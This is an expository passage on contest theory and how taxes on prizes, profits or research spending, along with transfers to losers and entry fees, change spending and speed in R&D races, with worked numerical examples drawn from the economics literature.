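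This only happens if the stronger firm would earn more from winning. A profit threshold doesn't level a contest between firms that differ only in their costs. As Baye and colleagues point out, a firm that needs less money for the same effort behaves like one that values the prize more. Suppose both firms would earn 100 million from winning, but each unit of effort costs firm 2 twice as much. Measured by the effort it would be willing to make, firm 2 is again half as strong as firm 1. A 50% levy on profits above 50 million would leave either firm 75 million if it won, so the ratio between their strengths does not change and both reduce their effort by a quarter.

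### Taxing one firm to subsidize another

The strongest use of the levelling effect combines a tax with a subsidy. *Equity and effectiveness of optimal taxation in contests under an all-pay auction* (Mealem and Nitzan, 2014) examines how an organizer should tax two unequal contestants to maximize their total effort, which is the opposite of slowing a race. The organizer may add to or subtract from each contestant's prize, but the expected tax must equal the expected subsidy.

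The best scheme makes the two prizes equal. In the example, firm 1 pays 25 million if it wins and firm 2 receives 25 million if it wins, so winning is worth 75 million to each. Each wins half the time, so the payments cancel out over many races. Total spending averages 75 million, twice the untaxed amount, and the winner's average spending rises from 29.2 million to 50 million.

The 2012 working paper of the same title proves that an even contest produces the most effort. The proof has to account for very unequal firms, where the stronger one nearly always wins, so a modest tax on its prize can finance a large subsidy for the weaker one's rare victories. If firm 1 values the prize at 100 million and firm 2 values it at 10 million, equalizing the values gives each firm a prize of 55 million and produces 55 million of spending. If firm 1 instead pays 30 million when it wins, the budget can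 support a subsidy of about 45.6 million for firm 2. The prizes are then 70 and 55.6 million, both larger than 55 million, but total spending is only about 50 million because the gap between the prizes discourages more effort than their larger size encourages.

In a lottery contest, the larger prizes matter more. Mealem and Nitzan show that the best balanced scheme for such a contest narrows the gap between the two prizes without closing it. If the prizes are initially worth 100 and 50 million in a simple lottery, the best scheme changes them to about 83 and 70 million. Total spending is then 38 million, about half of what the same organizer could get from an all-pay auction.

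The balanced budget is a strong assumption for a single race, because the organizer collects a tax or pays a subsidy depending on who wins. It is more natural when an organizer runs many similar contests, or when the contestants divide the prize. Mealem and Nitzan's survey *Discrimination in Contests* gives the example of a city that splits a construction project between two companies within a fixed budget. The survey also covers ways to level a contest without taxes, such as giving one side a head start or giving its effort more weight. Mealem and Nitzan consider these harder to implement and sometimes legally doubtful.

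The organizer doubled research spending under a balanced budget, but may nearly end it if allowed to keep a surplus. Suppose the organizer values a dollar of tax as much as a dollar of effort. The best scheme then takes firm 2's whole prize and almost all of firm 1's. Firm 2 withdraws, firm 1 wins with negligible effort, and the organizer collects nearly 100 million.

A government that wanted to slow the race while balancing its budget would widen the gap between the firms. A tax of 25 million on a win by firm 2 would raise enough expected revenue to fund a bonus of about 3.4 million for a win by firm 1. Total spending would fall to 15.5 million and the winner's spending to 13.5 million, both lower than under a 50% tax on all firms. But this policy would slow the race by protecting the leader, firm 1, which would win 88% of the time.

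Rival governments can produce a similar gap without trying to slow anything. In Kai Konrad's 2000 model of trade policy, which Minchuk and Sela describe as an all-pay contest, two governments can each tax or subsidize their own exporting firm. In equilibrium, one government subsidizes its firm and the other taxes its own, and both countries are better off than without intervention.

A simplified example shows how both countries can gain. Suppose winning is worth 100 million to each firm. Without intervention, the firms spend 100 million between them and neither country gains anything. Now one government taxes its firm 50 million if the firm wins, and the other adds 25 million to its firm's prize. Total spending falls to 35 million. The subsidized firm wins 80% of the time and expects a profit of 75 million, which leaves its country 55 million ahead after the cost of the subsidy. The taxed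 firm still expects no profit, but its government collects an average of 10 million. A national tax on one of two equal firms therefore slows the race, though the same tax on a firm that was well ahead could speed it up.

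## What is taxed, and who receives the money

A 50% tax can halve research spending, reduce it by a fifth or leave it unchanged, depending on which costs the firms can deduct. How the government uses the revenue matters just as much. Suppose two firms compete in a lottery contest and the government takes 30% of the prize. Each firm spends 30% less if the treasury keeps the money, 60% less if the losing firm receives it, and 30% more if the government uses it to subsidize research.

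### Three tax bases

Take a lottery contest between two firms for a prize of 100 million dollars. When both firms spend x million, a little more spending by one of them raises its chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4x) per million. A firm stops when that rate, multiplied by the winner-loser gap, equals the after-tax cost of another million. Without a tax, the gap is the whole 100 million, and the condition gives the same 25 million as before:

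100/(4x) = 1, so x = 25

A 50% tax on the gross prize, with no deductions, lowers the gap to 50 million and leaves the cost of research unchanged:

50/(4x) = 1, so x = 12.5

Now suppose that the government taxes the winner's profit after its own research costs, and gives losers no relief. The winner keeps 0.5(100 − x) and the loser is out the full x, so the gap is 50 + 0.5x. Another million of research costs a firm half a million if it wins and a million if it loses, or 0.75 million on average, since each firm wins half the time:

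(50 + 0.5x)/(4x) = 0.75, so x = 20

Finally, suppose that the government taxes every firm's profit and refunds half of every loss. The gap is 50 million again, but another million of research now costs only half a million:

50/(4x) = 0.5, so x = 25

This tax is neutral because it halves a firm's profit from every possible budget, so the most profitable budget stays the same. The table below compares the four cases, with money in millions of dollars.

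| 50% tax on | Spending per firm | Average revenue | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| The gross prize | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| The winner's profit | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Every firm's profit, with refunds | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |

The gross prize tax raises twice as much as the neutral tax, yet the firms are equally well off under both. The extra 25 million is money they would otherwise have spent competing with each other. The firms do worst under the tax on the winner's profit. It takes less from them than the gross prize tax does, but they spend 15 million more in total on research.

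Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, derived a formula that covers all of these cases. Let P be what the winner receives and Q what the loser receives, before research costs. Let c and d be the after-tax cost of a dollar of research to the winner and to the loser. Each firm then spends

(P − Q)/(3c + d)

The winner's costs have three times the weight of the loser's. A deduction for the winner and a refund for the loser both make research cheaper, but the deduction also makes winning more attractive, while the refund makes losing less costly. Starting from the gross prize tax, the deduction alone raises spending from 12.5 million to 20 million, and the refund alone raises it only to 14.3 million.

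### Taxes that do not reduce effort

In *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, Glazer and Konrad (1999) considered taxes on realized profits and on spending, in lottery contests and in contests that the highest bidder wins. They found conditions under which a tax does not reduce effort, and under which it raises revenue without reducing the firms' profits.

*Strategically Equivalent Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2014) includes a lottery contest in which profit is taxed only when it is not negative, so losers get no relief. Each firm spends (1 − t)V/(4 − 3t), the general form of the 20 million above. This is less than the untaxed V/4 at any positive tax rate, but only slightly less when the rate is low. A 30% tax reduces spending from 25 million to 22.6 million. A tax on the winner's profit leaves spending in this contest unchanged only if the government also refunds losses at the same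 rate.

The result is different if a firm's lender bears the cost of losing, as when an entrepreneur borrows to fund research and goes bankrupt after losing. With no tax, two such firms would each spend a third of the prize, or 33.3 million, if lenders do not charge more for riskier loans. A 50% tax on the winner's profit would not change this, because each firm makes a profit only when it wins and the tax halves that profit at every level of spending. A 50% tax on the gross prize would still halve each firm's spending, to 16.7 million.

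A tax on research spending can raise revenue without reducing profits. Suppose firms must pay the government one dollar for every dollar they spend on research. In the lottery contest, each firm spends 12.5 million on research and pays 12.5 million in tax. Its total outlay is 25 million, the same as without the tax, and it still wins half the time, so its expected profit is unchanged. Research is the same as under the 50% tax on the gross prize, but the treasury collects 25 million instead of 50 million and the firms keep the difference.

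In an all-pay auction between equal firms, profit taxes can't reduce expected profit either, because there is none to begin with. If the government taxes only the winner's profit, the probability that a firm spends x or less becomes

G(x) = x / [(1 − t)V + tx]

With a prize of 100 million and a 50% tax, budgets still range from zero to 100 million, but smaller ones become more likely. Average spending per firm falls from 50 to 38.6 million, and the treasury collects an average of 22.7 million, which equals the two firms' combined savings. If the government also refunds half of the loser's costs, spending returns to 50 million per firm and average revenue falls to zero. A neutral tax collects a share of expected profit, so it can raise money only where firms expect a profit.

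Loss relief is rarely equal for all firms. An established company can usually deduct the cost of a failed project from its other profits, while a start-up with no other profits cannot. It may be able to use the loss later, but at a discount rate of 5%, a deduction ten years from now is worth only 61% as much as one today. Katz and Rosenberg (2000) found in *Some Implications of Corporate Taxation for Rent-Seeking Activity* that corporate taxes favor established firms in this kind of competition and can shut new corporations out entirely.

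The lottery contest, in which the two firms would be equal without the tax, shows how large this advantage could be. If a 50% profit tax applies to both firms but only the established one gets relief when it loses, the established firm spends 24.5 million and the start-up 18.5 million. The established firm wins 57% of the time and expects an after-tax profit of about 16 million, compared with 7 million for the start-up.

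### When firms do not know their rivals' values

The examples so far assume that each firm knows what winning is worth to its rival. In *Carrots and sticks*, Minchuk and Sela studied an all-pay auction in which each firm knows only what winning is worth to itself when it chooses how much to spend. The government taxes the winner's profit once it can observe it, and losers get no tax relief.

Consider two firms whose values are equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Firms with higher values spend more, so the firm with the higher value wins. Write x(v) for the spending of a firm with value v. If that firm instead spends as much as a firm with value s would, it wins with probability s, and its expected profit is

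s(1 − t)(v − x(s)) − (1 − s)x(s)

In equilibrium, no firm can gain by imitating a firm with a different value, so this profit must be highest at s = v. Setting its derivative to zero there and adding up over all values from 0 to v gives

(1 − tv) · x(v) = (1 − t) · v²/2

Without a tax, a firm spends v²/2. The tax multiplies that amount by (1 − t)/(1 − tv), which depends on the firm's value. The results for a 50% tax are:

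| Firm's value | Spending without tax | Spending with 50% tax | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.225 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

A firm with the highest possible value is almost certain to win and get the deduction, so the tax halves both its gain from winning and the cost of its research. A firm with a very low value expects to lose and get no deduction, so the tax affects it almost like a tax on the gross prize and nearly halves its spending.

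A tax on the winner's profit reduces expected total spending by 18%, from 0.333 to 0.273, and the winner's average spending by 15%, from 0.25 to 0.212. A 50% tax on the gross prize would halve both. A government trying to slow the race would therefore achieve much less with the tax on profit, which reduces spending least among the firms most likely to win.

Minchuk and Sela considered an organizer that wants both effort and revenue. If costs are proportional to effort, a tax at any rate increases the sum of effort and revenue. In the example, the sum rises from 0.333 to 0.5. Refunding losers' costs at the same rate restores every firm's original effort but leaves the sum at 0.5, because the refunds reduce revenue by exactly as much as they increase effort.

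Minchuk and Sela showed that even an organizer that cares only about the winner's effort and the money does better with refunds than without them, if costs are convex and the tax rate is low enough. Losers who get part of their money back compete harder, which forces the winner to do more.

An earlier paper, *Subsidy and taxation in all-pay auctions under incomplete information*, finds that a subsidy for research costs leaves each firm's expected profit unchanged, because competition turns the whole subsidy into additional effort. A tax on research costs reduces research but leaves firms' total outlay and expected profit unchanged, as in the lottery contest.

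### Research in one country and profits in another

A multinational firm may deduct its research costs in one country and earn the profits from its discovery in another. *Multinational taxation and R&D investments* (De Waegenaere, Sansing and Wielhouwer, 2012) models a patent race between such firms. In the model, a higher tax rate in the country where the firms do their research reduces research spending if the winner also produces there, but increases it if the winner produces abroad.

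In a simplified lottery contest, a higher home tax rate can increase research. Two firms deduct their research costs at home, whether they win or lose, and the winner pays a 20% tax abroad on a prize of 100 million. With a home tax rate of 20%, a dollar of research costs a firm 80 cents after tax, and each firm spends 25 million. Raising the home rate to 30% lowers that cost to 70 cents, and each firm's spending rises to 28.6 million. Because the foreign tax on the prize stays the same, the higher home rate acts only as a larger research subsidy.

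The home country pays for that subsidy. At a rate of 30%, the deductions cost it about 17 million in the example, and it collects nothing from the winner. In De Waegenaere and colleagues' model, too, the present value of domestic tax revenue is positive if production takes place at home and zero or negative if abroad. A country that raised its tax rate to slow a race could therefore speed it up and lose money.

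### Paying the levy to the loser

Suppose the government takes 30% of the 100 million prize, with no deductions, in the lottery contest between two firms. If the treasury keeps the 30 million, the winner receives 70 million and the loser nothing. Each firm spends a quarter of the gap between them, or 17.5 million. If the loser receives the 30 million instead, the gap is 40 million and each firm spends 10 million. The gap is smaller because the 30 million is both taken from the winner and given to the loser.

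The next table shows the results of other ways to use the money, in millions of dollars. Spending on research includes any subsidy, and the winner's and loser's receipts are before research costs.

| Use of the 30 million | Winner receives | Loser receives | Research per firm | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Treasury keeps it | 70 | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
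| Both firms share it equally | 85 | 15 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Loser receives it | 70 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| It subsidizes both firms' research | 70 | 0 | 32.5 | 17.5 |

Sharing the revenue equally does not affect research, because each firm gets its 15 million whatever happens. Only a payment that depends on the outcome changes the incentive to win. The same distinction matters for the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI developers to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

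A government that taxed the prize to slow the race would speed it up instead if it spent the revenue on research subsidies for the same firms. The 30 million covers about 46% of the firms' research costs. Each firm still pays 17.5 million itself, but now does 32.5 million of research.

Both firms expect more profit when the loser receives the levy than when there is no levy. The arrangement works like an enforceable agreement to compete less, so firms might want to set one up themselves. In a lottery contest, an agreement to give the loser half of the prize would eliminate research spending, because winning and losing would be equally good.

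A payment from the winner to the loser reduces research spending only if it does not depend on what the loser spent. Chowdhury and Sheremeta show that if the winner must instead reimburse the loser's research costs, each firm spends 25 million, as much as without any transfer. The winner then pays the loser 25 million, which narrows the gap between winning and losing and so weakens the incentive to spend, but reimbursement also makes research cheaper, and the two effects cancel out. A fixed payment of 25 million would reduce spending to 12.5 million per firm.

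With more than two firms, the losers divide the money, so the transfer does less to narrow the gap between winning and losing. If three firms compete, a 30% levy reduces each firm's spending by 30% if the treasury keeps the revenue and by 45% if the two losers share it. With ten firms the reductions are 30% and 33%, so who receives the revenue hardly affects spending.

### Races in which the loser also gains

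Unlike a lottery contest, which always has a winner, a race to make a discovery pays nobody until a firm succeeds. Firms therefore have a reason to do research even if they do not mind losing.

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro distinguished these motives in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (1987). A firm's stand-alone incentive is what it would gain from making the discovery if no rival would otherwise make it. Its incentive to pre-empt is how much better off it would be making the discovery itself than having a rival make it.

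Suppose a firm's business is worth 40 million today, and would be worth 100 million if the firm made the discovery and 10 million if its rival did. The stand-alone incentive is 60 million (100 − 40) and the incentive to pre-empt is 90 million (100 − 10). A levy of 18 million on the winner reduces these to 42 million and 72 million. Paying the 18 million to the loser lowers the incentive to pre-empt further, to 54 million, but leaves the stand-alone incentive at 42 million.

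Marion Stewart extended the theory of patent races to losers who share in the reward, in *Noncooperative Oligopoly and Preemptive Innovation Without Winner-Take-All* (1983). In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) worked out how the loser's reward determines whether two competing firms do more or less research than they would if they cooperated. He studied such rewards because of evidence that patents protect inventions imperfectly, so that firms can profit from imitating a discovery as well as from making it.

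In Doraszelski's random-discovery race, two identical firms pay for research until one succeeds. As in Lee and Wilde's model, a firm's incentive is the winner's reward minus the profit it expects from continuing the race. A payment to the loser raises that expected profit, which gives both firms less reason to hurry.

His numerical example has a discount rate of 5% and square-root returns to research. With the prize scaled to 100 million dollars, the race lasts three years on average without a levy. The following table shows the levy's effects in this example, with money in millions of dollars.

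| | Winner receives | Loser receives | Spending per firm per year | Expected wait | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 100 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 years | 27.8 |
| Treasury keeps 30% | 70 | 0 | 3.1 | 4.2 years | 18.2 |
| Loser receives 30% | 70 | 30 | 1.7 | 5.6 years | 31.5 |
| Loser receives 50% | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 10.5 years | 29.4 |

Again, the race slows more if the loser receives the 30% levy than if the treasury keeps it. Dividing the prize equally would end research in a lottery contest, but it does not in this race. Equal division removes the incentive to pre-empt, but each firm still has its stand-alone incentive because it would rather have 50 million soon than late.

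If the two firms cooperated to maximize their joint profit, they would each spend about 1.6 million a year and expect to wait 5.9 years for the discovery. Competition makes them spend nearly four times as much per year and lowers their joint profit from about 63 to 56 million. This comparison leaves out customers, who might prefer the earlier discovery under competition.

Doraszelski showed that several combinations of rewards lead competing firms to choose the cooperative pace of research. The firms' expected profits depend on which combination is used. In the scaled example, the treasury could take about 51% of the prize and keep it, leaving each firm with an expected profit of about 12 million. A transfer of about 32% from winner to loser would produce the same pace and an expected profit of 31.5 million per firm. The government could also leave the prize untaxed and pay the loser just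 over 80 million from other funds, which would raise expected profit to 63 million per firm.

When the loser's reward is less than the expected profit from continuing the race, each firm's research hurts its rival, and the firms do too much research from their own point of view. They do too little when the reward is greater than that profit, because each firm then benefits from its rival's success and is tempted to let the rival pay for the discovery. In Doraszelski's example of free and immediate imitation, both firms receive the full 100 million once either succeeds. They take an average of 6.9 years to make the discovery, but would take only 3.9 if they cooperated.

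When the losing firm can imitate the discovery, the expected wait also depends on whether a tax covers that firm's earnings. Suppose the winner would earn 100 million from the discovery and an imitating loser 60 million. Without a tax, the expected wait in the same model is 4.9 years. A 30% tax on both firms' earnings lengthens it to 6.4 years. If the tax applies only to the winner, the wait grows to 7.7 years, because the winner keeps 70 million and the imitator still gets 60 million. Exempting the imitator lowers the tax bill but gives each firm more reason to wait for the other to succeed.

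## How many firms enter

Most of the examples so far held the number of firms fixed. A prize tax also discourages some firms from entering, and in a lottery contest a 75% tax halves the number that enter. The remaining firms spend more than they would if all their rivals had entered, but the discovery still comes later than it would with every firm competing.

### The number of entrants

Suppose that a firm must pay an entry cost F, perhaps to equip a laboratory, before it can compete in a lottery contest. The payment doesn't improve its chance of winning. With n identical firms, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the after-tax prize in equilibrium and wins one time in n. Before subtracting F, it expects a profit of

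(1 − t)V/n − (n − 1)(1 − t)V/n² = (1 − t)V/n²

Firms keep entering as long as this covers the entry cost, so the number of entrants, rounded down to a whole number, is

n = √((1 − t)V / F)

Suppose the prize is 100 million dollars and entry costs 1 million. Without a tax, ten firms enter and spend 9 million each on research. A 75% tax reduces the prize to 25 million, so only five firms enter and spend 4 million each. Total research spending falls from 90 million to 20 million.

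If all ten firms had stayed, each would have cut its research spending to 2.25 million. With a prize of 25 million, another million of research pays for itself only if it raises a firm's chance of winning by at least four percentage points, which is the rate when ten firms spend 2.25 million each. If five leave and the others keep spending 2.25 million, the rate rises to about seven points per million, because a million is now a larger share of total spending. The remaining five therefore spend more, until each reaches 4 million. Together they spend 20 million, compared with the 22.5 million ten firms would have spent, so the increase replaces most but not all of the lost research.

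Because firms enter until nobody expects a profit, research and entry costs add up to the after-tax prize. They total 100 million without the tax (90 + 10) and 25 million with it (20 + 5). The treasury's 75 million therefore equals the amount that firms no longer spend on the race. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, showed that when entry costs are low, firms use up nearly the whole prize even if research has diminishing returns. This holds whether firms enter one after another or all at once.

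The order of entry can matter when the tax is very high. At a rate of 96%, the formula gives exactly two firms. *The optimal entry fee-prize ratio in Tullock contests* (Jia and Sun, 2021) models firms that decide simultaneously whether to enter, which makes the number of entrants random. If there are very many potential entrants, and those that enter can count their rivals before setting their research budgets, a 96% tax still leaves about two firms on average, but about 14% of the time no firm enters.

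### How exit affects speed

We can convert these results into expected discovery dates by modeling a random-discovery race between patient firms that pay for their research at the start. If a firm's discovery rate is proportional to its spending, this race is equivalent to the lottery contest, and the expected wait depends only on total spending. If the rate is instead proportional to the square root of spending, the wait also depends on how many firms share that total. Firms then keep more of the prize as profit, so it takes an entry cost of 5.5 million, rather than 1 million, to limit the untaxed race to ten firms. At the higher entry cost, a 75% tax reduces the number to three.

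The table compares the expected waits, if the untaxed race would take one year in both cases.

| Returns to research | No tax | 75% tax, all ten firms stay | 75% tax, firms free to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to spending | 1 year | 4 years | 4.5 years |
| Square root of spending | 1 year | 2 years | 4.2 years |

Exit adds little to the delay in the first row but doubles the wait in the second. With diminishing returns, a firm that cuts its budget keeps its most productive spending. If it leaves, that spending is lost, and the remaining firms can replace it only with less productive spending. A forecast that assumes a fixed number of firms could therefore be badly wrong in the case where a tax seemed to save money with little loss of speed.

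Exit does more damage when firms pay year by year, because a firm with fewer rivals has less reason to hurry. In the earlier example with three firms, square-root returns and a 50% tax, suppose the tax also drives one firm out. If firms pay at the start, each of the other two raises its spending from 5.4 to 6.2 million, and the expected wait grows from 1.4 to 2 years. If they pay yearly, each cuts its spending from 4.2 to 3.2 million a year, and the expected wait grows from 1.6 to 2.8 years.

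### Too many laboratories

Loury asked whether free entry brings in the right number of firms. His model has no separate entry cost. If research has diminishing returns from the first dollar, a small enough laboratory is always profitable, so the number of firms has no limit. If returns increase at first, entry stops at a finite number of firms, because a very small laboratory achieves too little to be profitable.

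Each of those firms is too small to do research at the lowest cost. Zero profit means that (1 − t)V · h/(a + h + r) = x. Combining this with the first-order condition for the best x gives

h′(x) = [h(x)/x] · (a + h + r)/(a + r)

The last fraction is greater than one, so another dollar would raise the discovery rate by more than the firm's average dollar does. Fewer, larger firms could therefore achieve the same total discovery rate for less money. Loury concluded that too many firms enter, even if the prize equals the social value of the discovery. The result about scale does not hold in Lee and Wilde's version.

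The after-tax prize no longer appears in the equation, so a prize tax cannot bring firms up to the efficient size and may even make them smaller. In the square-root example, a firm gets the highest discovery rate per dollar when it spends 11 million, including the entry cost. The tax reduces the number of firms from ten to three and each firm's spending from 10 million to about 8.3 million.

In *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (1983), Pankaj Tandon treated research as a common pool, much like the fisheries in Barzel's comparison. A new boat receives the average catch, although much of what it lands would have ended up in other nets. Suppose that any number of laboratories can join a race for a 100 million dollar prize, at a cost of 5 million each. Every laboratory has a discovery rate of 0.1 per year, and the discount rate is 5%. With n laboratories, each expects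 to win

100/(n + 0.5) million

Nineteen laboratories enter. The nineteenth expects to win about $5.1 million, but its entry raises the laboratories' combined expected winnings by only about $140,000. The rest would otherwise have gone to the other eighteen. Combined profit would be largest with three laboratories, at about $71 million, compared with $2.4 million with nineteen.

An 80% prize tax would leave three laboratories in the race and raise the expected wait for the discovery from about six months to three years and four months. Three would be the right number for society only if the discovery were worth no more to society as a whole than the prize is to the winner.

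Crowding also affects which problems firms work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) found that competition draws too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns, so firms tackle good problems too soon. In their model, the total value of research falls to what it would be if all resources went to the least valuable problem that anyone solves. If the total amount of research were fixed, taxing every prize at the same rate would not correct this, because it would not change how the problems rank.

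### Which firms leave first

Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, studied research tournaments between firms with different costs. With a fixed prize, such a tournament is a lottery contest. Write c for what a unit of research effort costs a particular firm, and C for the sum of these unit costs over all m active firms. The firm's chance of winning is

1 − (m − 1)c/C

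A firm's expected profit before the entry cost is the after-tax prize multiplied by the square of its chance of winning. That chance doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so a prize tax would drive no firms out if there were no entry cost. If firms must pay to enter, the one with the highest unit cost leaves first because it has the smallest profit to cover the entry cost.

The next example has three firms, a prize of $100 million and an entry cost of $3 million. Effort costs firms B and C twice as much as it costs firm A.

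| Prize tax | Firms that enter | A's chance of winning | Total research spending | A's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | 60% | 56 | 33 |
| 50% | A and either B or C | 67% | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| 75% | A | 100% | Almost none | 22 |

Firm A does better under the 75% tax than under the 50% tax. Once the rate passes 73%, the last rival can no longer recover its entry cost, and A gets the remaining prize without competing for it. In a real race, A would still have its stand-alone incentive to do research, but it would have no rival to beat. A high tax on the prize could therefore protect a leading firm, especially in an industry with large entry costs, such as frontier AI.

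This danger is smaller when entry is cheap and there are many firms of each type. Cornes and Hartley found that only the most efficient type then enters, and that the contest is almost as intense as one between identical firms. In that case, a tax reduces the number of entrants without making the field less equal.

### Entry fees and auctions

A government that wants fewer firms in a race could charge for entry instead of taxing the prize. In the first example, with a prize of 100 million and an entry cost of 1 million, a fee of 3 million per firm also reduces the number of firms from ten to five. But the fee and the tax have very different effects on research, as the table shows in millions of dollars.

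| | Firms | Research per firm | Total research | Entry costs | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax or fee | 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 75% prize tax | 5 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Entry fee of 3 | 5 | 16 | 80 | 5 | 15 |

The fee halves the number of firms but cuts research by only a ninth, because the five remaining firms still compete for the full prize. Even a fee of 24 million, which leaves two firms, reduces total research only to 50 million. An entry fee is therefore better for saving the cost of duplicate laboratories, while a prize tax is better for slowing the race.

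A fee can even increase research if the organizer adds the money to the prize. Fu and Lu (2006), in *Contest Design and Optimal Endogenous Entry*, found that the prize and entry fee that produce the most total effort from a fixed budget always attract exactly two contestants. Their total effort equals the budget minus their entry costs. With a budget of 100 million and the same entry cost of 1 million, the organizer charges each firm 48 million and offers a prize of 196 million. Each firm then spends 49 million on research, for a total of 98 million, more than the ten firms spent without a fee. If entry cost a firm more than 25 million, the organizer would have to subsidize entry to attract a second contestant.

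An organizer needs to know the firms' costs to set the right fee. Fullerton and McAfee proposed auctioning a limited number of places instead. If cost differences between firms follow a fairly regular pattern, a sponsor can obtain a given amount of research most cheaply by admitting two firms.

However, an ordinary auction may not select the two most efficient firms, depending on how costs vary. Suppose the highest bidders enter and all pay the highest losing bid. A firm's own bid then matters only when the firm is about to lose its place, which means the other entrants have outbid it. If low-cost firms bid more, a low-cost firm in that position would face rivals with even lower costs. Its place might then be worth less to it than a place among weaker rivals would be to a high-cost firm, so the low-cost firm might not bid more.

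The auction always fails if the firms start with inventions of different quality. A firm whose invention is already too good to be worth improving would bid nothing, because if it only just won entry, another entrant would have a better invention and would win the contest.

Fullerton and McAfee's solution is an all-pay auction for the places, with a fixed interim payment to every firm admitted. Better-qualified firms then always bid more. The size of the interim payment does not affect the sponsor's expected cost, because firms raise their bids enough to cover it.

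Auctioning places also changes the effect of a prize tax. If the government sells two places to identical firms in the first example, each place is worth 24 million to a firm without a tax and 5.25 million with a 75% tax. Two firms enter either way, but the tax reduces their total research from 50 million to 12.5 million. The government collects 75 million from the prize but receives 37.5 million less for the places.

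Something similar may happen when a private company controls access to a contest. *Optimal Price of Entry into a Competition* (2021) finds that a profit-maximizing gatekeeper raises the price of entry when the prizes are more valuable, but admits as many contestants as before. By the same reasoning, a tax on the prizes would lower the price of entry and leave the number of contestants unchanged.

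### Newcomers who take the taxed firms' place

When some contestants put in less effort, the contest becomes less crowded and more attractive to everyone else. In *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking*, Rothschild and Scheuer (2014) work out what this means for income taxes when people can earn money by productive work or by competing for rents, and the government sees only their total income. They discuss races to make a discovery as one application.

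A simplified version of their opening example has a fixed prize of 100 million dollars, which contestants divide in proportion to their effort. A unit of effort by a generalist would earn 1 million in ordinary work, so generalists join until total effort reaches 100 units and a unit earns 1 million in the contest too. Specialists, who can only compete, supply 40 of these units. If the government taxes the specialists and they cut their effort to 30 units, generalists supply ten more. Total effort in the contest is still 100 units, but ordinary output has fallen by 10 million. In this example, the best tax on the specialists is zero, even though they produce nothing.

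A tax on the prize itself avoids the problem because newcomers pay it too. At a rate of 30%, total effort falls to 70 units, and 30 units of generalist effort return to ordinary work. The problem arises when a tax misses some potential entrants or falls equally on income from the contest and from ordinary work.

The usual benchmark for a corrective tax is the Pigouvian rate, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others. Rothschild and Scheuer found that the best correction through an income tax is generally below this rate if the harm falls mainly on other contestants, because the tax draws new people into the contest. In a version of the model fitted to American data from 2013, with finance and law used to represent rent-seeking, the best correction was 53% of the Pigouvian rate.

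The best correction is higher than the Pigouvian rate if the harm falls mainly on productive work. Rothschild and Scheuer give the example of employees who compete for rents by routing paperwork through their own desks, which slows everyone else down. Taxing this makes ordinary work more productive, so some people who were competing for rents go back to ordinary work.

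## Races with several stages, and one race after another

In most of the earlier examples, firms chose their spending without watching their rivals' progress. But many projects have visible milestones, such as a working prototype or a successful drug trial. A firm whose rival reaches a milestone first may slow down or give up, and a prize tax can make giving up more likely. When one race follows another, a lasting tax slows research less, because each winner keeps its profits for longer before the next winner displaces it.

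### When a small lead is enough

In the standard random-discovery race, past research doesn't help, so no firm can be ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole (1983) assumed instead that a firm's discovery rate rises with the time it has spent on research. If two firms work at the same fixed pace, the one that started first always has the higher rate, although the other could still win by luck.

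Suppose the race is profitable for one firm but not for two. The leader is the first to gain enough experience that continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. From then on it will stay, and the follower would lose money by staying too. Both firms foresee this, so the follower drops out at once, even if it is only a day behind and has almost an even chance of winning.

A tax can create this situation. Suppose research costs each firm 10 million dollars a year, and a firm has no chance of success in its first two years and a discovery rate of 0.5 a year after that. Ignoring discounting, two firms racing for 100 million each expect a profit of about 20 million, so both stay and the discovery takes three years on average. After a 50% tax on the prize, two firms would each expect to lose 5 million, while a lone firm would expect to earn 10 million. The firm that started a day later now quits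 immediately, and the expected wait rises to four years.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found something similar when firms take turns spending money and their progress doesn't depend on luck. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If a firm can profitably finish in one move, it will, so a rival further back has no reason to spend anything. The same reasoning applies one move earlier, and so on back to the start.

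A firm further from the finish can still win if it values the prize more than its rival does, because it may be willing to outspend that rival. For firms with diminishing returns, Vickers worked out how much further back such a firm can start and still make its rival give up. With square-root returns and equal discount rates, a firm that values the prize twice as much as its rival can start up to 41% further from the finish. Taxing both firms at the same rate does not change this limit.

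The tax still slows the winner. Suppose a firm that spends x million a year covers √x units of distance a year, and must cover 10 units to earn 100 million. If the discount rate is 5% and the firm has no active rival, it takes 5.1 years to finish without a tax and 7.6 years with a 50% tax.

### How a follower can stay in the race

Fudenberg and his co-authors concluded that a follower competes only if it has some chance of taking the lead. For example, if the project requires a preliminary discovery, the less experienced firm may be lucky and make it first, and its rival may then drop out. Both firms may therefore compete at first, even if they could not both make a profit by staying to the end.

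A follower can also catch up if the leader learns of the follower's progress too late. In another of their models, a firm can take one step per period at low cost, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and sees its rival's choice only after making its own. A firm that is two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader continues at one step per period. A tax changes neither decision as long as finishing remains profitable.

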